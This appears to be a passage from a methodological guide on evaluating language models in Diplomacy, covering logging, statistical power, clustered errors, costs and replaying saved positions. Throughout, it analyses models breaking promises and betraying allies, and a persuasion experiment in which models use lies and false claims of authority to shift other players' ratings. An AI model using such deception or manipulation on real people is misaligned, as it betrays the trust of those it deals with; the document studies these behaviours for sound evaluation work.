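| Model returned | claude-opus-5-5 |
| Settings | effort high, output limit 16,000 tokens |
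| Attempt 1 | sent December 2, 2026, 14:03:11 UTC; reply after 21.4 seconds |
| Tokens | 6,210 in, 1,140 out |
| Output | full text, including the order "A PIC S GERMANY A RUH - BEL" |
| Engine check | rejected as invalid |
| Attempt 2 | sent 14:03:33 UTC; no reply within 30 seconds |
| Order submitted | A PIC H (Picardy holds) |
| Source of order | harness default |

A judge that sees only the final order will mark the promise as broken. The record shows that the model tried to keep it but put "GERMANY" where the notation does not allow it, and the retry timed out.

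The record for each game should include the exact version of the harness code (the commit identifier, if the code is in Git), the game engine version, the seat assignments, the seeds, and all messages, orders and results. Duffy and colleagues helpfully cite version 1.1.2 of the Python engine. The team should also record every game it started, including those that crashed, and give a reason for each exclusion. Crashed games are rarely a random sample. If long negotiations make crashes more likely, excluding crashed games tends to remove those with the most negotiation.

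A complete log takes little storage. Twenty games of 1,400 calls each produce 28,000 records. At an average of 6,000 tokens per call and about four characters per token, the text comes to less than 700 megabytes before compression. The team should remove any API keys before publishing the log.

Other game studies show ways to organize the release. Khoj, in which language models play the bluffing card game Coup, keeps its code, prompts and raw game logs in one public repository, so a single commit identifies all three. *AgentTexasPoker Simulation Logs* packs the complete logs of a poker study into one archive per run, which preserves the original folders and keeps the number of files manageable. A website that shows games can't replace such an archive. For example, the public page for *Cogplomacy* offers replays from recent rounds only, so anyone who wants to cite a game there should save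 it.

### The public materials for AI Diplomacy

The proceedings version by Duffy and colleagues gives addresses for two repositories, AI_Diplomacy for the code and ai-diplo-results for the data. It does not describe the data's contents or identify the version of the code that produced them. The code version matters because there are many. A reader commenting on the article in Every counted 64 forks, which are copies that other people can develop separately.

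*Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), a report file from a public copy of the code, shows how much a summary can leave out. It covers a game of May 17, 2025, that o3 won as Germany. The file lists the model in each seat and counts 228 notable moments, including 84 betrayals. For the ten top-scoring moments, it gives the promise, the orders and the consequences. It does not include the prompt version, settings, seed, code version or the name of the model that scored the moments. Three of the seven players ran through OpenRouter, and the file does not identify the companies that hosted those models.

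Two of the ten moments involve a hold, the same order that a time-out produces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing Italy, promised Germany in Fall 1908 that its army in Rumania would support an attack on Warsaw. The army held, and the attack failed. The same thing happened in Fall 1909. Italy may well have done this on purpose, since in 1909 it was also talking with Turkey about joint action against Germany. But if the harness of May 2025 already used default holds, Claude may instead have tried to order the support and written the order incorrectly both times. Reading the raw replies would quickly settle the question.

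Another entry is plainly doubtful. The file scores Italy's betrayal of Austria in Winter 1907 at 10 out of 10, but the promise is "not explicitly stated" in the text that the scoring model received. The model inferred an alliance from a phrase about a former Habsburg ally. Players only build or disband units in winter, so Italy could not have attacked then. The same file has Italy taking Trieste in 1902 and Vienna in 1903, so the entry may be describing those older captures. Readers can remove it from the total of 84 betrayals only if they have the messages and orders.

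The paper itself also has gaps, some of them contradictions between passages.

| Matter | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the persuading in the persuasion experiment | Turkey (main text) | France (appendix to the 2025 version) |
| The baseline prompts | "minimal instruction" | "months of optimization and testing" |
| Number of models | 13 benchmarked, 16 evaluated | two dozen listed, 12 with scores |
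| What a model sees when it writes orders | not the full negotiation log | a template with a slot for the round's messages |

Which power the persuader plays matters for rerunning that experiment, because Turkey, unlike France, sits in a corner of the map. The inconsistency may be a simple slip, and the saved position would show which power is correct. The contradiction about messages has wider consequences because it affects how to explain broken promises. Forgetting is a good explanation if the model sees only its own summary when it writes its orders, but a poor one if it sees the talks again. A saved prompt from a single order call would show which it sees. The template is not enough, because the harness may leave the slot for messages empty.

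Gemma-3-12b, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-mini appear in the paper's results but not in its list of tested models. Both versions of the paper print a sample of the board text for an Italian army in Venice, with slightly different wording. Both samples list Tyrolia as an uncontrolled supply center, but it is not a supply center in the standard rules. The samples may be hand-made illustrations, or the harness may have given the models a false target. The proceedings version refers readers to appendices for the full prompts but has no appendices, so readers also need the 2025 version.

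### What a log is worth after a model is retired

A complete log remains useful after the provider shuts a model down. A team can replay the boards, have a new judge score the old promises, correct a mistake in how the harness parsed the orders, or count how many holds were defaults. It can also send the saved prompts to a newer model to see whether it would have kept the same promise in the same position.

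A complete log does not let a team play new games with a retired model. Nobody can extend the eight games behind each published betrayal rate to twenty, or find out how the model would have reacted to a prompt without "Expand aggressively". Claude 3.7 Sonnet is no longer available, so if the raw replies from the 1908 game are lost, nobody can ask it for Italy's orders again. Providers usually announce shutdown dates in advance, so a team can use the remaining weeks to make the calls it is most likely to need later, such as paraphrased prompts and a few hundred answers to saved positions.

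The log is also incomplete for many commercial reasoning models, because the provider returns only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it. The harness asks for some reasoning along with the orders, but the model writes that passage for the reader, and it may differ from the reasoning that led to the decision. The team should save any summary the provider returns, and the number of reasoning tokens if the provider reports it. A jump from 800 to 8,000 tokens in the phase when France attacks Italy suggests that the model found the decision difficult, but does not show whether it thought about its promise. For a model that returns no reasoning, the best remaining evidence is the diary. A team that runs an open-weights model on its own server can save every token it generates.

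## How many games are needed

Whether a set of games supports a claim depends on how many there are and how much their results vary. The benchmark of Duffy and colleagues used 20 games per model, which was enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank the strong ones. Comparing betrayal rates or showing that a model never does something can take more than 20 games.

### Why the game is the unit

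A full game has 50 movement phases. If the judge keeps one promise from each, 20 games yield 1,000 promises by France. Treating these as 1,000 separate observations would make the betrayal rate look far more precise than it is, because promises in the same game share a board, a set of neighbors and a diary. A single event, such as an Italian attack in 1902, may lead France to break dozens of promises to Italy over the following years, and that event may not occur in the next game.

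Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage gets several answers wrong. One such test, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated that its standard error, the typical sampling error of an average, was 0.44 points when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages.

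His formula works for Diplomacy if a broken promise counts as 1 and a kept one as 0. For each game, the team subtracts the overall betrayal rate from each value, adds up the results and squares the total. It then adds the squares from all the games, takes the square root and divides by the total number of promises. Suppose France makes ten promises in each of four games and breaks 2, 3, 7 and 8 of them. The overall rate is 50%, the game totals are −3, −2, 2 and 3, and their squares add up to 26. The standard error is √26 / 40, or 12.7 percentage points. The usual formula for independent observations gives only 8 points.

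A large number of games can mislead in the same way. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), ten language models each write five programs that play StarCraft. With 12 other entrants, the field is 62, and every entrant plays every other six times, for a total of 11,346 games. But the uncertainty about a model comes mostly from variation in the quality of the programs it writes, and there are only five per model. McPheeters therefore reports the average rating of the five. In Diplomacy the model makes its decisions afresh in every game, so the game is the right unit to count.

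### What the published scores reveal about variation

The 2025 version of the paper by Duffy and colleagues lists scores for 12 models, each playing 20 games as France. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Game Score | Standard deviation between games |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 5.9 |
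| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 2.3 |

The paper doesn't define the ±, which could be a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. However, it reports that o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points with a p-value of 0.79, which is consistent with only one of the three.

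If the ± is a 95% interval, the standard errors are 1.58 for o3 and 1.89 for Kimi-K2 (the printed figures divided by 1.96). The standard error of the difference is √(1.58² + 1.89²) = 2.46. The gap of 0.65 between the two models is 0.26 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.79. If the ± were a standard error, the p-value would be 0.89, and if it were a standard deviation, 0.55. Multiplying the standard errors of 1.58 and 1.89 by √20 gives the standard deviation between single games, about 7 points for o3 and 8 for Kimi-K2.

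*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends 95% intervals as the default, while Miller prefers standard errors in parentheses, printed with the number of questions and clusters. Either is fine if it is labelled, so that readers don't have to work out which one is reported. A Diplomacy table should also give the number of games.

The best models are the hardest to rank because their scores vary much more than the weak models' scores. A strong model wins some games early, for 50 points or more, and places in the middle in others. A weak model with a score near 30 usually survived as France to 1925 with about five centers, so its results differ little from game to game.

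Duffy and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, and found a correlation of 0.65. Each model is one data point in that calculation, and there are only 12, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89. The benchmark probably tracks general ability, but the interval is too wide to show how closely.

### The number of games for a given gap

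Before playing, a team can estimate how many games it needs from the variation between games and the smallest gap it wants to detect. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two models' standard deviations and *d* is the gap, the number of games per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *d*².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real gap of size *d* four times in five. For o3 and Kimi-K2, *s*₁² + *s*₂² is about 121, and the formula gives these results:

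| Gap in Game Score | Games per model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 |
| 7 points | 20 |
| 5 points | 38 |
| 3 points | 106 |
| 2 points | 238 |
| 0.65 points | 2,250 |

About twenty games are needed to detect a gap of seven points. The top six models span only 3.1 points, and the highest and lowest of them, o3 and Llama 3.3 70B, do not differ significantly (p = 0.13). Weak models need far fewer games by the same formula. Mistral-Small and Gemma-3-12b would need only about ten each to reveal a three-point gap.

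Significant results from too few games also tend to exaggerate the true gap between models. Suppose o3 is truly three points better than Kimi-K2 and a team plays 20 games with each. The team has about a 23% chance of a significant result. The measured gap must be at least 1.96 × 2.46 = 4.8 points to be significant, so every significant result in o3's favor would overstate the true gap by 60% or more. A second team that used the published gap to decide how many games to play would then play too few.

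Miller's version of the formula also covers paired comparisons, where both models answer the same questions, and separates the variation between questions from the randomness of repeated answers. His worked example gives a paired variance of 1/9 for two scores with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. The correct value is 1/12, so the example needs about 727 questions instead of 969.

Duffy and colleagues suggest letting games run past 1925 as another way to separate the models. Good models would have more time to pull ahead, but each game would cost more and the scores might vary more. A few trial games would show whether the gap between models grows faster than the variation in their scores.

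### The no-press result and the risk of many comparisons

Duffy and colleagues ran no-press games to check whether good relations were holding o3 back. In these games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (p = 0.79) in games with negotiation.

The first result is fair evidence that o3 plays better than Kimi-K2 when nobody can talk. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 5.7 points. That standard error is about half the one for full press. If the team again played 20 games per model, scores probably vary less without negotiation.

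The claim about friendship requires o3's lead to be larger without messages than with them, which the published p-values do not test. The two leads differ by 2.45 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(1.34² + 2.46²) = 2.8 points, for a p-value of about 0.38. The interval for the full-press lead runs from −4.2 to 5.5 points, which includes the no-press lead of 3.1. Negotiation may hold o3 back, but there are too few games to show it. Detecting a difference of 2.45 points would take about 200 games for each of the four combinations of model and press setting.

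Comparing many models requires more games. Twelve models form 66 pairs. If all 12 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about three "significant" differences on average. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00076. Even the 5.8-point gap between o3 and Qwen3-235B (p = 0.002) is not significant at that level. Detecting a three-point gap at the stricter threshold would take about 239 games instead of 106.

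Naming one main comparison in the written plan avoids the stricter significance threshold that multiple tests require. The no-press result meets the threshold for two tests (0.025) but not for three (0.017), so whether it is significant depends on how many comparisons the team tried.

### Betrayal rates

Suppose a team wants to separate a model that breaks 35% of its promises from one that breaks 51%, roughly the published range. For rates, *p*(1 − *p*) takes the place of the squared standard deviation:

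*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.16² ≈ 147 promises per model.

At 50 promises a game that would be only three games, but the calculation assumes independent promises. The design effect corrects for this. It is the factor by which observations from the same game inflate the variance, and for *m* promises per game it equals

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *r* is the correlation between promises in the same game. At *r* = 0 a promise gives no hint about the others. At *r* = 1 France either keeps every promise in a game or breaks them all.

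| Correlation within a game | Design effect | Promises per model | Games per model | Variation in the betrayal rate between games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 147 | 3 | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 867 | 17 | 17 points |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 2,308 | 46 | 28 points |

Duffy and colleagues do not report the correlation, but a team can estimate it from a few trial games. The last column gives the standard deviation of the betrayal rate from game to game for a model that breaks half its promises. A standard deviation of about 17 points implies a correlation near 0.1. The correlation probably differs between models too. Of the four models in the 2025 work, Kimi-K2 had the steadiest rate across games, so it is safer to plan with the higher correlation.

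Extra promises per game hardly help once the correlation is substantial. At a correlation of 0.3, a team would still need 147 × 0.3 = 44 games even with unlimited promises per game. Judge errors shrink the measured gap between models, which raises all these figures.

The published betrayal rates come from eight games per model. With 50 promises a game, an experiment of that size would detect a true gap of 16 percentage points between two models about half the time if the correlation between promises in the same game is 0.1. If the correlation is 0.3, it would detect the gap about one time in five.

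The narrower claim that Kimi-K2 breaks neutrality promises more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (29.9% against 10.4%) is easier to support, because the gap is larger relative to the rates. Testing it takes about 63 independent promises per model. Only about 15 of Kimi-K2's 50 promises in a game would be neutrality promises, so about 10 games are needed at a correlation of 0.1 and 22 at 0.3. Eight games are nearly enough at the lower correlation. The claim is plausible, and a modest number of new games could settle it.

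### Behavior that never appeared

Sometimes the interesting result is that something did not happen, for example that a model never attacked an ally it had signed a pact with. If the behavior occurs in a share *q* of all games, the chance of not seeing it in *n* games is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest rate that the games leave plausible:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

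| Games without the behavior | Highest plausible share of games |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that never betrayed an ally in 15 games might still do so in almost one game in five, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 games, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of games.

The sample size must again be the number of games. If France made 750 promises in those 15 games and broke none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.4% on the betrayal rate per promise, but only if the promises were independent. If betrayals cluster in games where France is winning, and France was not winning in any of the 15, the 750 promises are much weaker evidence than 750 independent ones would be.

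A difference between zero and a small count may not be statistically significant. If model A betrays an ally in none of 15 games and model B does so in three of 15, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.22. Model B would have to betray an ally in five of its 15 games for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

### Which seats to play

The 12 published scores are all for France. More games as France narrow the interval around France's score but provide no information about Turkey. *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions, which usually has a wider interval. Evaluators should state which one they are estimating.

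A team with a small budget can keep the model in one seat and limit the claim to that seat. "Model A breaks more promises than model B when each plays France" is a good finding. To make the claim without specifying a power, the team needs to rotate the model through all seven powers, which means playing a multiple of seven games. Twenty-one games give three per power, which is enough for an average over the powers but not for a claim about any one of them. A claim about one power would take the full number of games for that power alone.

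Both models should play the same seats, and the analysis should compare them seat by seat, Austria with Austria and Turkey with Turkey, to remove the variation between seats. If average scores differ between seats with a standard deviation of five points, ignoring the seats when calculating the error raises the variance from about 61 to 86, and the team will need about 40% more games for the same statistical power.

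When seven different models play together, a team can arrange seven games so that each model plays every power once. The team should choose the arrangement at random, because if it moves every model one seat along after each game, some models will always play next to each other. The seven scores from one game depend on each other, since the powers compete for the same 34 centers, so seven games with seven models do not give 49 independent results.

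Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower, similarly plays mirrored games in which the models swap teams. The LessWrong post *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* describes a Werewolf-style test in which players see only pseudonyms and the experimenter swaps in one model at a time. Hiding the names is worth copying because opponents whose prompts include "France (o3)" may react to the brand as well as to France's messages.

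With enough data, researchers can analyze games, seats and prompts together with a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much each contributes to the variation. NIST recommends a version of it for AI evaluations. Its estimates are often more precise, but they rest on more assumptions, and 20 games provide little data for checking those assumptions.

### Calculating the interval and deciding when to stop

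For a simple average, such as the Game Score, the standard error formula is enough. For a betrayal rate averaged over promises, games and seats, the bootstrap is easier. The team draws 20 games at random from its 20, allowing repeats, and calculates the betrayal rate from every promise in the drawn games. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It must draw whole games, because drawing single promises would wrongly treat them as independent. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, offers clustered intervals, paired comparisons, the bootstrap and corrections for multiple tests. A team can use it for Diplomacy by entering the game as the cluster.

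Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, because it usually makes the uncertainty look much too small. For an average over games, replacing 1.96 with the value from the *t* distribution (2.09 for 20 games, 2.36 for eight) partly corrects this. The bootstrap interval for an average is also too narrow, by about 9% with 20 games and more than 20% with eight.

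Lowering the temperature is the wrong way to get smaller error bars. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Setting the temperature to 0 turns each chance into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

A team should fix the number of games, or at least the rule for stopping, before playing the first one. Adding games because the p-value is close to the threshold raises the risk of a false positive. If a team compares two identical models after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 games and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, it will report a difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%. A team that wants to look five times can use a threshold of about 0.016 at each look, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. Stopping because the money has run out does not raise this risk, as long as the results did not influence the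 spending.

Ending a series of games when something dramatic happens exaggerates how often it happens. Suppose a model betrays an ally in 10% of games, and a hobbyist plays until the first betrayal, then reports one betrayal in however many games that took. The reported rate will average about 26%.

### What the games cost

In 2025, Duffy and colleagues spent between $15 (Mistral-Small) and $250 (o3) to benchmark a model over 20 games, or $0.75 to $12.50 per game, including the six copies of Devstral-Small it played against. At those prices, the 106 games needed to resolve a three-point gap would cost about $80 for a model as cheap as Mistral-Small and $1,325 for one as expensive as o3. Resolving the 0.65-point gap would cost about $28,000 for o3 alone.

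A game among seven models as expensive as o3 would have cost about $83, or $1,660 for 20 games. A game with one o3 player cost $12.50. Since a game among small models costs about $0.75 in total, o3's six opponents account for at most about $0.65 of the $12.50, and o3 itself for nearly $12.

Prices have since changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 and $20. The estimates below assume that a seat makes 250 calls in a full game: 150 for negotiation, 50 for orders and 50 for the diary. They also assume that each call reads 6,000 tokens and writes either 1,500 or 5,000, including any reasoning that the provider charges for.

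| Model | Output per call | One seat, one game | Seven seats, one game | Seven seats, 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,500 tokens | $13.50 | $95 | $1,890 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5,000 tokens | $31 | $217 | $4,340 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,500 tokens | $34 | $236 | $4,725 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5,000 tokens | $78 | $543 | $10,850 |

The cost of a game depends nearly as much on how much the model reasons as on its list price, so a team should measure token use in two or three trial games before setting a budget. List prices alone can overstate or understate the difference in cost between models. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost only 75% more per task on its main set of tests.

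D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* provides a rough check on these costs by having nine current models run a fantasy role-playing game. The models cost 0.1 to 10 cents per player action, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 8 cents and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 0.2 cents. If a Diplomacy call costs about as much as one of these actions, a seat costs $20 per game for Opus and 50 cents for Haiku. The Opus figure falls between the lower estimates for Sol and Astra. The same page lists a median response time of 26 seconds for Grok 4.7, so a harness with a 30-second limit would probably replace many of its orders with holds, and the team would pay for games it couldn't use.

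OpenAI charges 90% less on both models for input that its server has recently stored, but the discount applies only if a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. The template printed by Duffy and colleagues has the current phase on its second line, so its opening changes every season. Moving the fixed instructions to the top would save money, but it changes the prompt, so a team should do it before the main run.

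A table of seven strong models costs seven times as much as one strong model among cheap opponents, but it produces data on seven models, so the cost per model per game is nearly the same. Cheap open-weights opponents are still preferable, mainly because a team can keep them unchanged.

### How other game studies compare

Twenty games per model is not unusually few for this kind of work. The counts in the table are totals for each study.

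| Study | Games | How the games are divided |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues | 240 | 12 models, 20 games each as France |
| Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* | 386 | One model plays the whole good team, another the whole evil team |
| fernando yt | 162 | Four models in So Long Sucker |
| Liang (2026), in *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* | 30 | Eleven models in every game |
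| MOVE 37's *The Better Angels of Our Machines* | 407 | 23 models across 17 different games |
| CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* | 650 | 13 models, one at a time |

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, spent about $20,000 on API credits for his Blood on the Clocktower benchmark. That included building the harness, so the games cost at most $52 each. He reports a gap of about 430 Elo points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to Astra winning 92% of their games. A difference that large would show up in very few games. Elo ratings also pool results from many pairings, so two models can be compared precisely without playing each other often. Pooling works for winning but not for betrayal, because a model may keep its word with one opponent and bully another, as Kimi-K2 did.

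So Long Sucker is a four-player game from 1950 in which a player must eventually betray an ally to win. It resembles Diplomacy but is far shorter, so one person can afford to run 162 games.

The 30 games in Liang's battle royale were too few to rank the models reliably. Eleven mid-priced models played on one map for $482, or about $16 a game. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 games, and the 95% interval for its win rate is 27% to 61%, far above the 9% expected if all eleven were equal. The evidence that it is better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second with five wins, is weaker, because two equal players would split 18 wins at least this unevenly about 10% of the time. Three models won no games, but this is only weak evidence that they are worse than average, since an average player would also go winless about 6% of the time.

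The models in that experiment also kept notes and a persona file from one game to the next, so the 30 games are one long series, not 30 replicates. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than these figures. According to *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, the same 30 games with top-tier models would have cost around $3,000.

MOVE 37 covers many situations but measures each one roughly, because its 407 matches average about 24 for each of its 17 games, shared among 23 models. It used 47.7 million tokens in all. At 7,500 tokens per call, a single Diplomacy game with 250 calls from each of seven seats uses about 13 million, so the same total would cover fewer than four games. CrucibleBench, where one model at a time explores a text world for up to 50 turns, ran its 650 sessions for $99.59, or about 15 cents each.

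The counts for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, are just as small. In a benchmark that The Decoder covered, each pair of models played ten games per role. A model that wins eight of ten games has a 95% interval for its win rate of 49% to 94%. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* includes a Werewolf leaderboard that lists the average cost per game next to each model's rating. Clocktower Radio also lists cost next to rating, and labels its ± as a 95% interval. Diplomacy tables would be easier to judge if they gave the cost per game, a 95% interval and the number of games.

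Few hobbyists can pay for 100 full games with a frontier model. They can still contribute usefully by playing 20 games, stating the smallest gap that 20 games can detect, and publishing the result of every game so that others can add their own under the same protocol. For questions about a single decision, such as whether France attacks an ally who has left a border open, replaying one saved position gives many more observations for the same money.

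## Replaying single positions when full games cost too much

To study a single decision, a team can save the position, change one condition and replay that phase many times. Duffy and colleagues call this Critical State Analysis. They replay a phase 30 to 120 times and estimate that this takes about 1/80 of the tokens of the same number of full games played to 1930. At that ratio, 120 replays use as many tokens as one and a half games. They say 120 replays cost less than $10. That figure probably refers to cheap models, since one and a half benchmark games with o3 as France cost about $19.

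### Loading a saved position

To replay Spring 1908 from a logged game, for example, the harness sets up the board and restores each power's diary, goals, ratings and order history as they stood then, because all of these go into the prompts. The experimenter changes one thing, such as a line in France's prompt or the model that plays France. The seven models negotiate and write their orders, the harness saves the result, and the next replay starts from the same position.

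*SPROUT* (2026), which branches software engineering agents from saved points in their work, requires the environment and the agent's context to describe the same moment. If a Diplomacy harness loaded the 1908 board with diaries from the end of the game, the prompts would mention future wars. The team can rebuild the board by feeding the saved orders into the game engine, then compare it with the log. Gonuguntla's *The Replay Gap* (2026) made a similar check on coding agents and found one mismatch in 11,702 repeated actions.

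The number of model calls depends on where in the phase the replay starts. If it starts before the talks, it takes 28 calls, or 35 with one diary summary per power, and France makes new promises each time. If it starts after the talks, it takes one call for France's orders, and the promise is the same in every replay. Replaying only the orders can measure whether a model keeps a given promise, but not whether it would have made that promise.

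The team should compare the changed replays with fresh, unchanged replays, because the original game is only one of many ways the position could have played out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, saved 30 games of Werewolf at the start of each day and ran 4,335 replays of single days, rewording one player's messages in most replays. Even without rewording, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. Simpler wording raised that share by about two percentage points, which could be chance. Without the unchanged replays, the researchers might have concluded that simpler wording changed 16% of votes. The replays cost about $195 in total, or 4.5 cents each.

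### The persuasion experiment

Duffy and colleagues used replays to study how well one model can persuade another. They built a position for Spring 1920 in which every other power rated Turkey an enemy, and instructed Turkey to improve those ratings in one phase of talks. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played Turkey in separate replays, with Mistral-Small playing all the other powers. Each model playing Turkey tried each of six strategies 20 times: reason, a sincere apology, lies, appeals to empathy, appeals to fairness, and a false claim of authority over the recipient. The 360 replays used about as many tokens as four and a half full games.

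An attempt succeeded if another power moved its rating of Turkey away from Enemy by any amount. False claims of authority succeeded 31% of the time and lies 11%. Apologies also did much better than reason, empathy and fairness, which achieved very little. False claims of authority moved the ratings furthest, more than twice as far as the best of the other strategies, which succeeded about as often. GPT-4.1-mini had little effect with any other strategy.

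The proceedings version by Duffy and colleagues plots these success rates with 95% Wilson intervals. The usual interval for a rate *p* from *n* trials is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), which breaks down when successes are rare. For 0 successes in 20 trials it has no width at all, as if 20 failures proved that a strategy never works. A Wilson interval instead contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

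(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This gives an interval from 0% to 16% for 0 successes in 20 trials, and from 1% to 24% for 1 success in 20. According to the figure's caption, the intervals for reason, empathy and fairness overlap zero. Taken literally, this means those strategies never succeeded, since a single success lifts the lower limit above zero.

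The paper does not give the denominator of these rates. With normal rounding, neither 31% nor 11% is possible with 20 trials, or with the 60 trials that the three persuaders made in total with each strategy. Duffy and colleagues probably counted each recipient separately, which gives 120 answers per persuader and strategy if all six other powers were still in play. With 120 answers, the Wilson interval would run from 23% to 40% for the 31% rate and from 6% to 18% for the 11% rate. The true uncertainty is larger because the six recipients in a trial run on the same model and may read the same public message.

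The experiment has no control in which Turkey sends ordinary messages. The near-zero results for three strategies partly make up for this, because they suggest that Mistral-Small rarely softened its ratings by chance. A bigger limitation is that the experiment measures ratings rather than orders, so a power that moves Turkey from Enemy to Unfriendly counts as persuaded even if it would have attacked Turkey that same season.

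### Why one position is not enough

Replays of one position estimate how a model behaves in that position. If France attacks its ally in 60 of 120 replays, the Wilson interval for its attack rate there is 41% to 59%. In another position, where the ally has an army next to Marseilles, France might attack only 10% of the time, and more replays of the first position would not reveal this.

To estimate a model's average behavior, a team has to allow for two kinds of variation: the rate differs between positions, and the outcome differs between replays of the same position. If the team replays *S* positions *R* times each, the variance of the average is

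(between-position variance) / *S* + (within-position variance) / (*S* × *R*).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, apply this formula to programming tests, with problems in place of positions. Adding replays shrinks only the second term, while adding positions shrinks both terms.

If a replay uses 1/80 of the tokens of a game played to 1930, 20 such games use as many tokens as about 1,600 replays. Benchmark games stop in 1925, so the figure for 20 of them is closer to 1,300. Suppose the between-position variance is 0.02 and the within-position variance is 0.2. These values fit a model that attacks in about a third of replays on average and whose attack rate has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between positions.

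| Positions | Replays of each | Standard error of the attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.142 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.037 |
| 160 | 10 | 0.016 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.012 |

Spreading the same budget over 160 positions instead of 16 cuts the error by more than half. One replay per position would be slightly more precise, but the team could not tell variation between positions from variation between replays of the same position. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item to estimate both variances. They also found that treating all runs as independent made the intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been.

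Their formula for the best number of repeats also takes costs into account:

*R* = √((within-position variance × cost of a new position) / (between-position variance × cost of a replay)).

With the variances above, the best *R* is about 3 if preparing a position costs as much as one replay, and 10 if it costs as much as ten, perhaps because someone has to check by hand that France has made a promise. The best *R* rises to 28 if every position requires a new full game.

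Evidence from other tests also favors more items over more repeats. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on a knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that first added questions and then reworded prompts. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for dividing a fixed budget between tasks and repeats, and its intervals narrow when repeated runs agree. The variance may be split differently for Diplomacy decisions, which is another reason to run a pilot.

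### Choosing the positions

The team should write down the rule for choosing positions before looking at any results. For example, it could list every movement phase in its logged games in which France has an open non-aggression promise to a neighbor and a unit that can enter that neighbor's territory, then draw one such phase at random from each game. Drawing eight phases from each of 20 games would also give 160 positions, but positions from the same game share a history, so the standard error of 0.016 would be too small. In that case, the team should calculate the interval by resampling whole games, as Li, Liu and colleagues did.

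Replaying positions chosen for their outcome, such as the season when France stabbed Italy, inflates the measured attack rate, because a position where France attacks often is more likely to have produced an attack in the original game. In the example above, the true average is 33%, but positions chosen because France attacked would average 39%. The bias can be much worse for rare behavior. If France attacks half the time in one position out of ten and never in the others, the true average is 5%, but the selected positions would average 50%.

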